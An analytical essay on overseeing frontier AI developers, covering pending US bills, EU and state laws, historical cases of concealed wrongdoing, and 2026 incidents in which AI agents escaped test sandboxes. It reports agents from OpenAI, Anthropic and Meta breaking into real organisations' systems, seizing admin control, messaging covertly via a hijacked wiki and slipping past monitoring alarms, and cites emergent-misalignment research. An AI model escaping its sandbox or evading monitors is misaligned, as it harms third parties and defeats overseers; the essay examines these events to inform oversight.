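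Frontier developers would have to adopt safety plans and give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours for those posing an imminent threat to national security. The 30-day deadline is longer than those in California and New York, but neither state gives its regulator access to a model before release.

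Warner asked for unanimous consent, which fails if any senator objects (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected. Few controversial bills ever have the support of all 100 senators, so his objection is little evidence of whether a majority would have voted for this one.

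Roll Call reports the senators' reasons. Warner called the bill "as pared down as possible" and said every senator he had talked to, in either party, thought Congress needed to act. He argued that if Congress failed on safety, it might also fail on jobs, liability and national security. Brian Schatz of Hawaii, a co-sponsor, asked whether companies heading for "the biggest IPOs in human history" (initial public offerings, or first sales of shares to the public) would put restraint ahead of their share price, regardless of any individual chief executive's character. Andy Kim of New Jersey pointed to safety incidents that AI companies had recently disclosed, and thought the bill could be part of a broader approach to keeping AI under human control.

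Cruz said he shared the concerns about safety but thought the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department. He wanted a role for "independent judges", and he wanted any federal standard to deal with what he called a patchwork of state laws. He also described AI as an economic and ideological race with China and warned against legislating hastily or in a closed manner. But fellow Republican Josh Hawley of Missouri called that same day in The Washington Post for mandatory national security tests before deployment.

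Warner was asking the Senate to pass an unnumbered bill without a vote, and a board that can set binding rules for a whole industry deserves more debate than that. But Cruz's call for a more careful bill is less persuasive because that bill was stuck too. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported on the morning of the objection that Cruz's negotiations with the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar were at a standstill. He did not expect a committee to take up their bill until after the November elections, if then.

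*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft by Senate negotiators in mid-September. The draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions, and let the federal government block unsafe models. It would also override state AI laws. If those included SB 53 and the RAISE Act, the federal government could block releases, but states would lose their quarterly reports on internal use. This could weaken oversight of a malicious project that never leaves the company. The advocacy groups behind the September letter oppose exchanging strong state laws for weaker federal ones.

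The senators were debating how far to trust companies that might be greedy, hasty or careless. None of the reasons Roll Call reports from either side involves a company or executive that means harm. The senators' concern is reasonable, but a rule designed for companies with those faults won't necessarily work against a malicious builder.

### Three gaps around internal models

Internal models are hard for outsiders to see because no customers use them. Kwon and Casper argue that the laws handle this poorly because they borrow from product safety law the assumption that danger begins when a company sells its product. They find three gaps in the laws: unclear scope, assessments that can't keep up with changing systems, and regulators who don't know which systems exist. Events since January 2026 have affected each gap differently.

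It is unclear whether the EU's AI Act covers systems that a company uses only internally. The European Commission says the Act does not apply to research and development until a system or model reaches the market. Kwon and Casper read it more broadly. The Act's definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it for the company's "own use", which could cover a system that only the company's staff use. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory notes that precede its articles, adds that when a developer builds its model into such a system, the model should count as on the market. On this reading, the research exemption covers only work done before a system is in use at all, and a separate exemption for systems that exist solely for scientific research should not cover AI that speeds up a company's commercial work. Nobody had tested these boundaries when they wrote.

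This reading is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that regulators would mostly receive only the high-level framework for internal systems. They reach that conclusion because the Code requires the detailed report when a developer places a model on the market. But if building a model into an internal system counts as placing it on the market, the developer might have to submit the detailed report too. If a regulator or court took this broad view, the Act could be a much better source of information about internal models than it appears to be.

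The two state laws explicitly require a developer to review its risk assessments before deciding to use a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. This matters less for the largest developers now than it did in January, because running thousands of AI agents, as Anthropic does, is extensive use by any reasonable definition. It is still unclear whether the requirement applies to a model that a handful of people use for a narrow purpose, which is probably what a malicious insider's project would look like.

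Companies can retrain an internal model, give it new tools or copy it into several versions at any time, without a release that would prompt a new assessment. The EU's Code deals with this better than a fixed timetable would, because it requires developers to update a model's report when the model's capabilities change materially, for example through new tools or more computing power. The state laws combine quarterly summaries with update criteria that the company chooses. Kwon and Casper object that under both the Code and the state laws, the developer decides which changes are large enough to count.

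Small changes can add up quickly. Suppose a company improves an internal model by 3 per cent a week on some measure of capability, and regards no single improvement as material. After 13 weeks, about the time between two quarterly summaries, the model is 47 per cent better. These figures are invented, but AI development has sped up enough to make the problem worse than it was in January. In six months, Anthropic's AI went from leading almost none of the company's AI research to leading about a quarter of it.

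**Unknown systems.** Regulators often have to know that a system exists before they can ask about it, and they may have no way of finding out about internal systems. Kwon and Casper give the example of a 2025 federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would let the government request a company's code, training data and model parameters. Officials would first have to know which companies to ask. New York's registration rule solves part of this problem by requiring large developers to identify themselves, but registration doesn't reveal what they have built. California had no register.

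Other dangerous industries face closer scrutiny. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at nuclear plants, with real-time access to monitoring data, and drug companies must submit detailed trial plans before testing a drug on people. In one way, these comparisons make AI look easier to regulate than it is, because a model is much easier to hide than a nuclear plant.

This gap seems to have narrowed only slightly. METR's examinations of internal models at four companies are an exception, but the companies chose to allow them. The accord's auditors could become another exception if they can examine models in training. As of September 2026, the coalition that wrote to the Senate still said that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight" into what the companies' models could do. Advocacy groups have an interest in putting this strongly, but nothing in the short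 summaries of the state laws contradicts this claim.

Warner's bill would not close the gap either, because it would give the board access to a model only 45 days before release. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it, so the board would have gained access after about four and a half months. The board would also have no right to see a model that the company never planned to release.

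### Malice or carelessness?

The quarterly summary that a company sends to California's regulator would look normal even if an executive had ordered a secret loyalty built into an internal model and a few trusted colleagues knew. Most of the people who write the summary would be honest and unaware of the loyalty, so they would report the risks they knew about. If the executive's accomplices wrote it, they would leave the loyalty out.

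A clean summary from a company may even be very slight evidence that the company is malicious. Suppose that 1 company in 100 has a malicious project and always files a clean summary, while honest companies report a problem in a fifth of their summaries. After a clean summary, the chance that the company is malicious rises from 1 per cent to about 1.2 per cent. If the clean result instead comes from an outside test that catches half of malicious projects and finds problems at a fifth of honest companies, the chance falls from 1 per cent to about 0.6 per cent. Self-reporting can reveal a great deal about honest companies, but only a check that the company doesn't control can provide evidence against its own account.

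The incident rules similarly work well for an honest company whose model does something alarming. For example, according to Mascellino, Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed testing incidents. But a malicious project that goes to plan may produce no incident to report until it has done its damage.

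SB 53 requires developers to explain how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk of a model getting around its oversight. That risk involves a model escaping the company's control, but a secretly loyal model might stay fully under the control of the person who ordered it. The first layer of the accord has the same weakness, because monitoring a model's alignment helps only if somebody checks whose intentions it is aligned with.

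Of the rules now in force, California's whistleblower protections seem the most likely to expose a malicious project, because they can help staff reveal information that the company's leaders want to hide. They would work best if the plotters needed help from the safety staff whom the law protects. The EU's power to request documents could help confirm a suspicion, and New York's register would give investigators a starting point, but in both cases investigators would probably need a tip from an insider first.

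The accord has more potential than any of these. An external auditor with access to a model's parameters, training data and development records might find something that the company's staff had missed or concealed, but one who can only query the finished model probably would not. The companies have not yet shown which kind of auditor they are hiring, and an executive with something to hide would have a strong reason to prefer the second.

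Rules meant to prevent carelessness can still make deliberate harm harder. In May 2025, someone at xAI got past the company's review process and changed Grok's instructions. A team that regularly tested such controls, as the accord's second layer requires, could have found the weakness first, whatever the person's motives were. Such testing would do more to stop a junior employee than a chief executive, who can decide how much the team tests.

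Warner's board would have government experts examine the model itself rather than rely on the company's description of it. That would make the board the most direct check on a malicious developer that planned to release its system. But the experts would have to recognise a hidden purpose within 45 days, in a model designed to behave normally.

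## What do past cases of deliberate wrongdoing show?

Nobody is known to have built the kind of malevolent AI that Pistono and Yampolskiy feared, so there is no record of overseers catching or missing one. But governments, sects and companies have deliberately broken rules about other dangerous things, and some hid it for years. Three of these cases are well documented. Economists have also measured what happens when a regulator changes its audits or sends inspectors.

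### A treaty without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention is the treaty that most resembles a global ban on AGI. It forbids states to develop, produce, test or transfer biological weapons. States signed it in April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975. For about 20 years it was the only treaty to ban a whole class of weapons of mass destruction, according to slides on the Soviet biological weapons programme from CISSM (2013), a centre for security studies at the University of Maryland.

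Britain's draft of the Biological Weapons Convention banned research and provided for on-site verification, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed both when they negotiated the final wording, according to CISSM's account of the talks. So no foreign inspector had a right to visit a Soviet laboratory, and a laboratory under suspicion could say it was only doing research. The EU's AI Act also exempts research, for better reasons, but this leaves a similar gap in oversight.

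The Soviet government set up Biopreparat, the agency at the centre of its programme, in 1973, a year after signing the treaty. The Federation of American Scientists' *Biological Weapons* puts the programme's peak staff at 25,000 to 32,000, though other estimates are higher. Biopreparat's own staff split their efforts about evenly between new weapons and cures or antidotes. Milton Leitenberg, an arms control scholar, counted 40 to 50 facilities across Biopreparat, which was nominally civilian, and the ministries of defence, agriculture and health. He gave that count in testimony to Congress, published as the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). With so much real medical work going on, even a visitor might have struggled to tell what a particular building was for.

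The Soviet Military-Industrial Commission supervised the whole programme, but on behalf of the state that wanted the weapons. An overseer who shares the builder's aim manages the work instead of restraining it. A company's safety committee would be no better if all its members were in on an executive's plan to build a malicious AI.

Outsiders learned the truth about Biopreparat mainly from people who left it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its four main research institutes, defected in October 1989, and Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, followed in 1992. An earlier clue came in 1979, when anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk. The Jamestown Foundation reported that President Boris Yeltsin later admitted an accident at a military laboratory had caused the outbreak. A right of inspection would have been especially useful in 1979, because inspectors would have had an obvious place to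 look.

Biopreparat's long secrecy counts against the argument that a big project can't stay hidden. Sixteen years passed between its founding and Pasechnik's defection. If 25,000 people had each had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of exposing the programme in that time, the chance that nobody did would have been about 8 per cent. The real chance per person was probably lower, because the Soviet Union punished disclosure harshly and many employees may not have known what their work was for. An AI company in a democracy leaks much more easily, but a state project could recreate the Soviet conditions.

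So a ban without verification did not prevent a large state programme. It is harder to say whether inspections would have prevented it. The treaty also deserves little credit for the compliance of the United States and Britain, because both had already stopped. The United States announced the end of its offensive programme in November 1969, and Britain gave up its programme before it proposed the treaty.

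Exposure did not clearly end the Soviet program either. Yeltsin ordered an end to offensive research in 1992, but historians quoted in the online encyclopaedia article *Soviet biological weapons program* say that his decree was not obeyed. Western officials still have doubts about Russia's compliance, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Russia Biological Overview*. It is also unclear why the Soviet Union wanted the weapons or whom it meant to use them against. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review of the standard history, lists both among the questions the book leaves unresolved. Because the motive is uncertain, it is hard to say what penalty, if any, would have deterred the Soviet leadership.

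### A sect with a weapons programme

On 20 March 1995, members of the apocalyptic sect Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo underground. Thirteen people eventually died and the attack injured more than 5,500, according to Zanders (2016) in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. The sect had attacked people with such weapons before, though those attacks are much less well known, according to Danzig, Sageman and Leighton (2011) in *Aum Shinrikyo*.

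Aum's biological programme is the most extensive known outside a government, Bleek notes in *Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons efforts*. It is also one of only two known attempts by non-state groups to make and spread anthrax or aerosolised biological weapons. The other is the anthrax letters sent to American media and politicians in 2001.

The only oversight of Aum was ordinary policing. A common explanation for the slow response is that Japanese police were reluctant to investigate a religious body. If so, they had legal powers but held back from using them, and stricter weapons laws would not have helped much. A government could show similar deference to an AI developer for other reasons, such as seeing it as vital in a race with a foreign rival.

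The sect exposed itself by attacking a crowded subway system. According to NTI, much of what outsiders know about its earlier work comes from interviews years later with members, some of them in prison or on death row. If regulators learn of a project only through an attack, oversight has failed to protect the victims.

Technical problems seem to have limited the harm more than the police did. *Aum Shinrikyo*, the interview study by Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (second edition, 2012), examines the sect's difficulties in producing its weapons. Bleek judges that repeated failures did not deter the sect. That persistence gave the police several chances to notice the programme, but it also means that Aum's modest results are no evidence that oversight worked. If AI removes some of these difficulties for later groups, they will have fewer failures for anyone to notice.

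The attack also led senior American figures to predict that terrorists would cause mass casualties with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. An outline from the University of Maryland, written about 25 years after Aum was active, is evidently scornful of those forecasts. A single case like Aum's provides very little evidence of how often to expect such a group.

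### Cheating software in 590,000 cars

Volkswagen faced far stricter oversight than Aum or the Soviet laboratories. Before selling a model in the United States, a car maker needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that the model meets emission standards, and applicants sign statements about what their cars contain. Around 2006, some Volkswagen engineers realised that a new diesel engine could not meet stricter American limits and also satisfy customers. They planned software that would recognise an official test.

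Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, with software that made the emission controls work fully only during tests, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. In normal driving, the cars produced up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which harm health.

In terms of the inspection game, λ, the chance that an inspection catches a violator, was close to zero. Testing more cars in the same laboratory would only have produced more good results. The cars had to be measured in conditions that the software did not recognise as a test, and outsiders did this.

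Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* describes how the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, had commissioned West Virginia University to test three European diesels: a Jetta, a Passat and a BMW X5. The researchers got puzzling results when they compared emissions on the road with those in the laboratory. Their analysis, which DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* dates to 2014, raised questions that led the EPA and the California Air Resources Board (CARB) to investigate further. Volkswagen admitted what it had done in September 2015, after the two agencies demanded an explanation, according to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*.

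Even then, the extent of the cheating emerged in stages. The EPA's first notice of violation, on 18 September, covered only the smaller diesel engines. A second notice, on 2 November, accused the company of similar cheating in some larger engines from model year 2014 onwards. On 19 November, Volkswagen officials told the EPA that the software had been in all the company's larger American diesels since 2009.

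Volkswagen deceived its regulators for years, but the regulators probably still shortened the deception. The university researchers had measurements that didn't make sense, but they couldn't make the company explain them. The regulators could, because they could withhold the certificates a car maker needs to sell cars. Without a regulator, the measurements might have remained a curiosity in a technical report. The regulators also needed the independent researchers, because they might otherwise have gone on testing cars in the laboratory.

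The penalties were severe. Volkswagen agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties and to accept an outside monitor, and prosecutors indicted six executives and employees, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. The $4.3 billion comes to about $7,300 per car, on top of a separate multi-billion-dollar settlement in 2016. But a company that saw only a one in ten chance of discovery would have expected to lose just $730 per car. The Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty in Connection with Conspiracy* calls the scheme "decade-long", so the threat of punishment evidently didn't deter the people involved. This fits Nagin's conclusion that the certainty of discovery deters more than the severity of punishment.

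A week after its first notice, the EPA announced that it would start screening cars for such software. Regulators often learn to look for a trick only after someone has used it successfully, which would be a dangerous way to learn about malevolent AI.

### Who pays the auditor?

The White House Accord calls for each AI company to hire its own outside auditor. The best experiment on this arrangement comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly report by a private auditor they choose and pay.

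Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to try something different. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They left 240 plants under the old rules and, for the other 233, which they had picked at random, made four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
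- Auditors received a flat fee from a central pool. It was 45,000 rupees (about $900) in the first year, compared with the average of 24,000 that plants under the old rules reported paying.
- Independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, without warning the plants.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeat measurements earned more.

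The old system's rules had looked strict. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. Yet an audit was often priced below the cost of measuring the pollution, so some auditors probably took no measurements.

For suspended particles, an important air pollutant, auditors under the old rules reported that 93 per cent of plants were within the legal limit, but when the engineering colleges repeated the measurements, they found 59 per cent above it. Most of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely put a plant within the limit.

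The table gives the effects of the new rules. Pollution is in standard deviations, which measure how widely readings vary from plant to plant.

| Outcome | Change under the new rules | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| False reports of compliance | 23 percentage points fewer, a fall of about 80 per cent | Yes |
| Pollution, all pollutants | 0.21 standard deviations lower | Yes |
| Water pollution | 0.30 standard deviations lower | Only at the 10 per cent level |
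| Air pollution | 0.05 standard deviations lower | No |
| Readings within the legal limit | 2.7 percentage points more | No |

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported higher pollution at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones, so better auditors can't explain the more truthful reports.

The figures for actual pollution come from a separate survey about six months after the last audits. Almost all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70 per cent of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10 per cent where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest reports seem to have changed behaviour only where a serious penalty was likely. The average effect also depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the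 most extreme readings reduced it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

Who pays the auditor clearly matters, but Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together and can't separate their effects. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. Without checks on their work, auditors could accept side payments from the plant, and if the plant still chose them, they could profit from a reputation for leniency. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which is some evidence that the bonus helped on its own. An AI law that paid auditors from a common fund, but let companies choose them and didn't have anyone repeat their tests, would copy only part of what worked in Gujarat.

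The state did adopt part of the reform. Its regulator began requiring random assignment of auditors in 2015, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* by J-PAL, the research network the economists belong to.

The same team also tested whether more inspections by the regulator would help. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) doubled the inspection rate for some plants and assigned the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. In a model based on the experiment, inspections cut pollution three times as much when the regulator chose which plants to visit as when the same number were assigned at random. Half the plants received less than one visit a year, while those the regulator expected to be dirtiest might receive ten.

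This complicates the case for inspecting AI projects at random. Random inspection wastes effort when the overseer already has a good idea who is breaking the rules. Gujarat's regulator could learn from a plant's history, but a malicious AI builder might carry out only one project, which would leave the overseer no history to learn from. A sensible overseer would probably follow up tips and warning signs first, and keep some random inspections for developers who raise no suspicion.

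### What inspections changed in California

A regulator's visit can also change what happens afterwards, even if the inspector finds little. Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency randomly chose some employers in dangerous industries for inspection. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 of the inspected workplaces with 409 similar uninspected ones in the same industries and regions.

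Injuries fell by 9.4 per cent at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 per cent. Both estimates are imprecise. The 95 per cent confidence intervals, which seem to be in logarithmic units, convert to falls of about 2 to 16 per cent in injuries and 8 to 40 per cent in costs. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment or sales or put firms out of business. The improvement lasted at least five years, as Levine (2012) told a House subcommittee.

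One study of workplace inspections counted injuries from insurance claims instead of employers' own safety logs. Inspectors often make employers keep fuller records, so an inspection can appear to cause injuries when the employer has only started recording more of them. AI regulators will face the same problem, because a rise in reported incidents after a new law may reflect better reporting rather than worse behaviour.

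Levine described the study to Congress as a randomised trial, the "gold standard" of evidence. Reviewers at the U.S. Department of Labor rated its evidence of cause and effect as moderate, because the researchers didn't know which workplaces had been in the random draw but not selected, and had to choose similar firms for comparison. The reviewers have the better argument, since only the inspected workplaces were chosen at random.

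A later study of federal inspections avoided this weakness. It covered 13,251 workplaces that had entered a real lottery between 2001 and 2010. According to Arnold Ventures, which funded the work, selection for inspection reduced serious injuries by 3 per cent on the measure the researchers had chosen in advance, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance. The published paper, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), reports a larger effect of 9 per cent, or 2.4 fewer serious injuries per inspection over five years. The 3 per cent figure understates the effect of an inspection because it includes workplaces that were selected but never inspected. It is still the safer guide to whether the programme worked at all, because the researchers could not have picked it after seeing the results.

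How thoroughly inspectors look also seems to matter. Researchers at the non-profit RAND studied a California rule that required employers to have a written injury-prevention plan. Medical Xpress (2012) reported that the rule had only a small effect, and that the lead author, John Mendeloff, thought the main reason was that inspectors often only read the employer's document. When inspectors investigated further and found that an employer was failing to train workers or deal with hazards, injuries there fell by more than 20 per cent over the next two years. Inspectors cited such failures in only about 5 per cent of inspections.

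Some of that 20 per cent may be chance, since injury rates tend to fall after a bad spell whether or not anyone visits. But the comparison raises doubts about the AI laws in California and New York, which also rely mostly on what developers write.

### How far the comparison goes

The three cases are famous because the truth came out, and any programme that was never discovered is missing from the list. This makes deception look shorter and less successful than it may really be. But the list also leaves out successes of oversight. A chemist who gives up on a plan because the police might find out leaves no trace, and a project that an inspector stops in its first month seldom becomes famous. None of the three discoveries began with a routine inspection, but this doesn't show that inspectors are useless, because the cases are better evidence of how oversight fails than of how often it fails.

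The two sets of experiments, by contrast, measure average effects quite well, but on people who mostly wanted to save money or trouble. The owner of a textile factory in Gujarat wants to keep it open, so the threat of closure works. Injuries at a Californian workplace usually result from carelessness, and a careless employer may welcome an inspector's advice. Neither has motives much like Aum's. Levine also told Congress that his method could not measure whether the threat of an inspection changed behaviour at uninspected workplaces. Whether that threat deters malicious builders is one of the most important things to know about them.

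The truth was also easier to check in these cases than it would be for AI. The engineering colleges in Gujarat could repeat an auditor's measurement with the same equipment, usually within a couple of weeks. No instrument measures an AI system's hidden purpose, so a second auditor may repeat the first one's mistake.

Software is easier to copy and hide than a factory. The Soviet programme needed dozens of facilities and a large test site, while a finished AI model fits on a few storage drives.

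Volkswagen is the closest of the three cases to a malevolent AI, because the deception was in software that lowered emissions whenever it detected a test. But the cars were on public roads, so university researchers could drive one with measuring equipment on board. Outsiders can't test an AI system this way when it is deployed only internally.

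## Does a harmful AI need a malicious builder?

The Soviet government, Aum Shinrikyo and Volkswagen's engineers all knew they were breaking rules. But an AI system can also do harm that nobody intended, and if that is the main danger, concern about malicious builders is misdirected.

A malicious builder could gain from missing oversight even if most disasters were accidents, so the objection doesn't refute the 2016 claim. But it does affect the purpose of oversight. Suppose, for illustration, that malicious builders have a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster over some period and well-meaning developers have a 5 per cent chance. Oversight that stops 80 per cent of the malicious attempts lowers the total risk by about 0.8 percentage points, while oversight that prevents only a third of the accidents lowers it by about 1.7 points. Oversight could therefore be well worth having even if it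 never stopped a malicious builder.

Accidents also require a different kind of overseer. Threats do little to prevent a mistake that nobody foresees, and an honest developer usually wants to hear about a problem. It needs an overseer who notices what its own staff have missed and can make it stop when stopping is inconvenient. Several AI companies turned out to need such an overseer in the summer of 2026.

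### The attack on Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed an intrusion "different from anything we had handled before" (quoted in Bailey, 2026, *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company*). Five days later, OpenAI announced that the intruders were its own AI agents.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the internet, and had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol did the rest.

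Nobody told the agents to leave the sandbox, but some of their tasks may have been impossible. No model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed when they began leaving messages for one another. The agents went looking for the answers and guessed that Hugging Face might have them.

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents ran code on Hugging Face's production systems, downloaded four private code repositories, and obtained credentials and limited internal data. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* reports that they did not tamper with any public models or datasets. The Decoder reports that they also compromised credentials on four other platforms. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) and colleagues from Redwood Research and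 METR found that about 700 agents joined the attack.

OpenAI had several earlier chances to notice that something was wrong:

| Date in 2026 | Warning sign | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using the improvised messages, and cases of forbidden internet access | The messaging continues |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags unusual network activity, which staff trace to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
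| 4–5 July | Agents' activity knocks out an internal service, and staff find that agents had taken administrator control of it | OpenAI takes the service offline and fixes weaknesses, then resumes cyber tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | The monitoring tool flags more unusual activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI stops the test and links the agents to the Hugging Face attack the next day |

Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the attack before OpenAI, the company responsible, did. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. By the time OpenAI understood its own role, Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder.

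OpenAI's tools raised alarms in June and early July. Staff investigated but underestimated what they found, and the leaders responsible for incidents did not realise how significant the agents' messages were. A check like this works only if an alarm goes off and somebody then stops the work. If each step has an 80 per cent chance of happening, the check works 64 per cent of the time.

OpenAI has since expanded its automated monitoring of the models' written reasoning. It says the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, though catching an attack is easier after studying it. A new rule about pausing may help more. On 27 June, the default was to let the activity continue, but staff are now expected to pause it if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm.

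### Three more break-ins

Anthropic began searching its own test records two days after OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company found six test runs, out of 141,006, in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. The six runs affected three organisations in total.

Claude's task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions said that it had no internet access, but this was false, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside company that helped to run the tests. Three models reached real systems:

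- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the company was real, and in none did it stop for that reason.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published harmful software, which 15 real systems ran in the hour or so before a public registry removed it. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials Claude then took and used. Early on, the model had reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, but it persuaded itself that it was in a simulation.
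- **An internal research model** broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

The earliest of these incidents happened in April, and nobody noticed them until Anthropic's review in late July. The two organisations Anthropic managed to reach hadn't detected anything either. Anthropic admits that it and Irregular could have checked for internet access beforehand and watched the test logs in real time.

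Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models believed they were following instructions in a simulation. This seems fair for much of what happened, but less so for Opus 4.7, which carried on after recognising a real company. The OpenAI case is harder to excuse, since those agents broke through controls, while the Claude models used a connection that somebody had left open. Anthropic notes that only its newest model stopped on its own, and rightly warns against concluding much from three incidents.

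Other organisations then found similar problems. According to the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, Meta discovered that its models had also got out and hacked into companies. The UK's AISI reported that agents in its cyber tests had taken unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations.

Anthropic looked for incidents only because OpenAI had gone public. If OpenAI had kept quiet, three organisations might still not know that Claude had broken into their systems. This is a good argument for requiring companies to report incidents, whether or not anyone is malicious.

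### What regulators did

The European Union's AI Office, which supervises developers of general-purpose models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, after the break-ins. It can now demand documents, conduct evaluations, request access to models and seek fines of up to 3 per cent of global turnover. The Next Web put the office's staff at 36.

OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the office documents, but it judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). By early December, the European Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January, according to people familiar with the matter in a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Officially, the Commission was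 still assessing the companies' replies.

The main legal obstacle is the AI Act's exemption for research. Some lawyers argue that it puts testing outside the office's authority, but Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The exemption seems hard to defend in this case because Hugging Face was not part of the test the agents were taking.

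OpenAI has also reported an earlier incident to the Commission. In the spring, its agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to exchange messages. The Act requires reports of serious incidents "without undue delay", but a spokesperson would not say when the Commission received this one, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

California's SB 53 might not have required a report on Hugging Face. The forum post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that the law counts a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury, although other parts of the definition might apply. Even if a report were filed, the public might not learn of it. CalMatters (2025) found that incident reports are closed to public records requests, and that the copies sent to the legislature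 and the governor may leave out what companies call trade secrets.

Two House members introduced the Frontier Act, which would let the government suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The inclusion of internal use matters because a law limited to released products would not have covered the main model in the Hugging Face attack. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* also lists the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to be able to shut down their systems.

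### How bad behaviour spreads in training

The agents in these incidents were taking tests that called for hacking. Research on emergent misalignment suggests that harmful behaviour can also appear when the task doesn't call for it. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour also behaves badly in unrelated settings.

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o further training on examples of programming help in which the code had security flaws that the user wasn't told about. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned. Some said that AIs should enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o never answered like this. On a wider set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the rate was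 about 6 per cent, which is probably the better guide to how common the effect is.

In one control group, a model trained on secure code behaved normally, so extra training on programming did not cause the harmful behavior. Another model learned from the same flawed code, but the users in its examples had asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. It also behaved normally. The apparent willingness to harm an unsuspecting user seems to matter more than the flawed code itself.

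In a later study, *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced misalignment at rates of up to 40 per cent by training models on other kinds of bad advice, and found the effect even in very small models. The effect can be easy to undo, but only if a developer notices it. OpenAI researchers reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that further training on a few hundred good examples made a misaligned model behave well again.

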